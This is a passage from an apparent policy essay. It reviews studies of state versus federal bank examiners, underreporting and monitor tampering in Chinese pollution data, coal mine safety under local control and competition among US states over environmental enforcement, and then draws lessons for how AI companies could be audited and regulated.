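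Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. For downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, the federal share was 69%. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest for the management rating, which depends most on the examiner's judgement.

Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervision, but their lending didn't grow more slowly. Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the six months before a federal examination. This probably made the measured gap smaller, because federal examiners saw them at their best.

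To test whether federal examiners were simply too strict, the researchers checked what happened to the banks later. If the past gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger, the bank was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank", meaning one rated 4 or 5. This result is a little circular, because a strict federal examiner can make a bank a problem bank by rating it 4. Other evidence avoids this problem. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the government's bailout money. But these are correlations, and existing weakness in the banks could have caused both the rating gaps and the failures.

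Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations for the leniency:

- **Local jobs.** When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its examiners and federal ones was about 50% larger. Closing a bank in a recession costs jobs and loans in the examiner's own state.
- **Skills.** States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.
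- **Corruption.** Examiners weren't more lenient in states with more corruption convictions. They were stricter in states where more of them went on to jobs in finance, perhaps because private firms hire the better examiners. But statewide measures like these could easily miss favours to individual banks.

The study also found that when federal and state examiners began taking turns, instead of both inspecting the same bank each year, ratings became milder than those of similar banks that had no rotation. A bank on the 18-month schedule could then go three years without a federal examination. If two regulators alternate, then half the time the company faces only the more lenient one.

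CSBS (2012), the state supervisors' professional association, objected to an earlier version of the study, saying that state and federal examiners share findings and often attend the same meetings, so a rating seldom belongs to just one of them. That description is fair, but cooperation should bring the two sets of ratings closer together, and a large gap remained. CSBS also argued that a harsher rating isn't necessarily more accurate, and that state examiners understand local conditions better. The later bank failures weaken this argument but don't settle it. Two of the four people who wrote the study worked at Federal Reserve banks at the time of the CSBS reply, so they, like CSBS, weren't entirely detached from the dispute.

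CSBS's best objection is that the rotation covered mostly small banks, whereas federal regulators were mainly responsible for the very large banks that needed rescuing in 2008. According to CSBS, none of the largest banks that taxpayers rescued had ever been on the list of problem banks or faced a formal enforcement action. The study is therefore good evidence that federal examiners were tougher on small local banks, but not that they would be tough on a company as important to the country as Citigroup.

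### Pollution readings that bypass the city

China's central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets since 2005, which gave those leaders a reason to understate pollution. City environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central government, which didn't check them. A bureau could leave out the smoggiest hours or report a lower number.

In 2012, cities began switching to an automated system that sent readings to the central government in real time and published them every hour. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) studied 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities before and after the switch. It focused on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, because the cities kept the same instruments and method for measuring it. Changing the reporting system would not itself change the true level of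 pollution, so a jump in the reported level on the day of the switch would suggest that the earlier figures were too low.

The cities switched at different times, with a deadline of 1 January 2013 for one group and 1 January 2014 for another. Readings rose as each city switched. This helps rule out causes such as a cold winter or a boom in steel production, which should also have raised readings in cities that still used the old system.

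Reported PM10 rose by an average of 35 micrograms per cubic metre after the switch and stayed higher. The new readings averaged 99.5 and satellite measurements showed no jump, so the earlier reports had left out roughly a third of the pollution. Some cities switched before their deadline and could have chosen a season with cleaner air, but this would have made the jump look smaller. The new system also required 20 hours of readings for a daily average instead of 12. Part of the increase may come from this stricter rule, although leaving out highly polluted hours was one way to hide pollution.

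The researchers made separate estimates for 74 cities and found clear evidence of underreporting in 33. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to underreport more. Using a different method, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) found in *Effortless Perfection* that about half of the cities they studied had reported suspicious PM10 levels around the cut-off for an official "blue-sky day" between 2001 and 2010.

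Beijing could set targets and promote or dismiss city leaders throughout this period, but it lacked reliable information because the officials it was judging supplied the figures. The public was misled too. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after the switch, though the government was also publicizing the dangers of pollution at the time.

### How cities got round the new system

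Some officials tampered with the automated monitors, often by spraying water near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government took control of the stations from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It paid the firms itself and usually split a province between two of them, which made it easier to compare neighbouring cities.

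Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then began giving other government contracts to the firm that ran their monitors. The likelihood that a city had given its firm such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After these contracts, the stations' pollution readings fell, but satellite readings didn't change. Officials also took fewer enforcement actions over air pollution against companies near the stations.

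The researchers roughly estimate that this collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities where it happened. Only cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted gave their monitoring firms more contracts. Ambition, which Wang and Yang found had distorted China's policy trials, seems to have distorted its pollution data as well. The central government had chosen the monitoring firms, paid them and received their data, but it hadn't stopped them from doing business with the cities they monitored.

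### Coal mines under local control

China gave local governments more control over coal mining from 1998 to 2000, then took it back. Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, found that death rates in the mines were higher when control was local. They attribute this to collusion, in which local officials let mines use dangerous but profitable methods.

An earlier version, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011), compares provinces' death rates in those three years with their rates in the more centralized years before and after, over the period 1995 to 2005. Its mathematical model of the collusion predicts fewer deaths where the media cover mining more, because a newspaper report about an illegal mine makes it riskier for an official to protect the owner. If that is right, a free press can make up for some of the weaknesses of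 local control, and the same decentralization would do less damage in Canada than in China.

The evidence is weaker than for banks because the reform was national. Anything else that changed in the coal industry between 1998 and 2000, such as prices, could also have affected deaths. The return to central control makes a coincidence less likely, because the other change would also have had to reverse at the right time. Local officials may also have concealed some deaths, and if they concealed more while they had control, the true increase was larger than the recorded one. The study can't separate the effects of local inspection from those of local control of information, because both could have changed in the same years.

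Competition between officials can affect safety even when the central government sets the targets. *Neighborhood Effects in Bureaucracy* (Shi and Xi, 2016) found that deaths from mining disasters in a Chinese city tended to rise and fall with those in politically competing cities. One explanation is that officials whom Beijing ranks against each other need only avoid doing worse than their rivals.

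### Do states relax when their rivals do?

In the United States, federal law sets the main pollution standards and states do most of the enforcement. They carried out 96% of inspections under the Clean Water Act in 2003, for example. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, tested whether states used this power to compete for investment. The study covers enforcement of air, water and hazardous waste law from 1985 to 2000, and its model has roughly this form:

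state's enforcement = δ × average enforcement in rival states + effects of the state's own politics and economy

If δ is positive, states move in the same direction as their rivals, but that alone doesn't prove a race to the bottom. Suppose Ohio and Indiana each inspect 30% of their factories a year. The race-to-the-bottom theory predicts that Ohio will cut its inspections if Indiana cuts to 20%, but will stay at 30% if Indiana rises to 40%, because Ohio then has an advantage.

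Konisky found that states responded to their rivals in both directions, easing enforcement when their rivals were laxer and tightening it when they were stricter. In *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, a companion paper on the same data, Konisky (2007) writes that these results support a race to the top as much as a race to the bottom. Konisky also tested whether states with small, slow-growing, mobile or heavily polluting industries were more likely to follow their rivals. Only the size of the economy seemed to matter, and the evidence for it was modest.

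Neighbouring states can also cut inspections at the same time because the same recession hits both. To deal with this, the companion paper uses only the part of rivals' enforcement that their population, income and urbanization can predict. The method works only if a rival's population and income don't affect the state's own enforcement except through the rival's enforcement, which is hard to verify.

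Konisky later reached a different conclusion. In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, he and Woods examined 35 years of enforcement against air pollution and surface mining and found the lopsided pattern that the theory predicts. For mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. The newer study covers a much longer period but omits water pollution and hazardous waste, so it doesn't simply overturn the earlier result.

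Many states have forbidden their own environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states helped spread these laws. If Congress set a minimum standard for AI safety, some states might likewise forbid their own agencies to exceed it.

### Which results carry over to AI

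The finding about local jobs applies to AI mainly in the places where AI companies are based. When a bank in Ohio closes, Ohio loses the jobs, but if Ohio's attorney general sues a chatbot company in San Francisco, most of the lost jobs would be in California. Ohio therefore has less reason to be lenient, and might even be too harsh because it bears few of the losses. California has more to lose, as do the Chinese provinces that review filings by their own companies. This is an argument for letting a regulator from outside the company's home region inspect it, whether that regulator is national or from another state.

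Local jobs matter more for robotaxis, which need depots and staff in each city, and for data centres. A state that wants a new data centre might enforce its rules less strictly against the company building it. Competition between states should have less effect on rules about chatbots. California's companion chatbot law protects users in California wherever the company has its office, whereas a factory can leave Ohio to avoid its inspectors and still sell its goods there.

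The results on examiners' skills probably carry over well to AI, because testing an advanced model requires even scarcer expertise than reading a small bank's accounts. They suggest that a state would gain more from training a few good engineers than from hiring many inspectors. It is much less certain that national inspectors would be tougher on the leading AI companies than state inspectors would be. These companies serve the whole country, so they resemble giant banks more than the small ones in the rotation study. A national government that considers them essential to its economy or its competition with China might be as reluctant to stop them as Ohio would be to close its largest bank in a recession.

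China's pollution monitors are the most useful precedent for AI. AI companies would be in the same position as the Chinese cities, since they hold the data and have reason to understate problems. Automatic reporting would help most where the harmful event is easy to define. For example, robotaxis could send regulators a record every time they passed a stopped school bus, which would have revealed Waymo's fault without Austin's cameras. Chatbots are harder to monitor because no instrument measures manipulation the way a monitor measures PM10, and sending every conversation to the government would seriously invade privacy. Regulators also have no equivalent of the satellite data that researchers used to check the cities' figures.

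AI auditors could face a conflict of interest like the one in the monitoring firms' contracts. Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor, whereas in China the central government at least chose and paid the firms. An auditor that also hopes to sell a developer security services or consulting has a reason to be lenient. Regulators could forbid auditors to do other work for the companies they audit, but few people are qualified to test advanced models, and some firms might then choose consulting over auditing.
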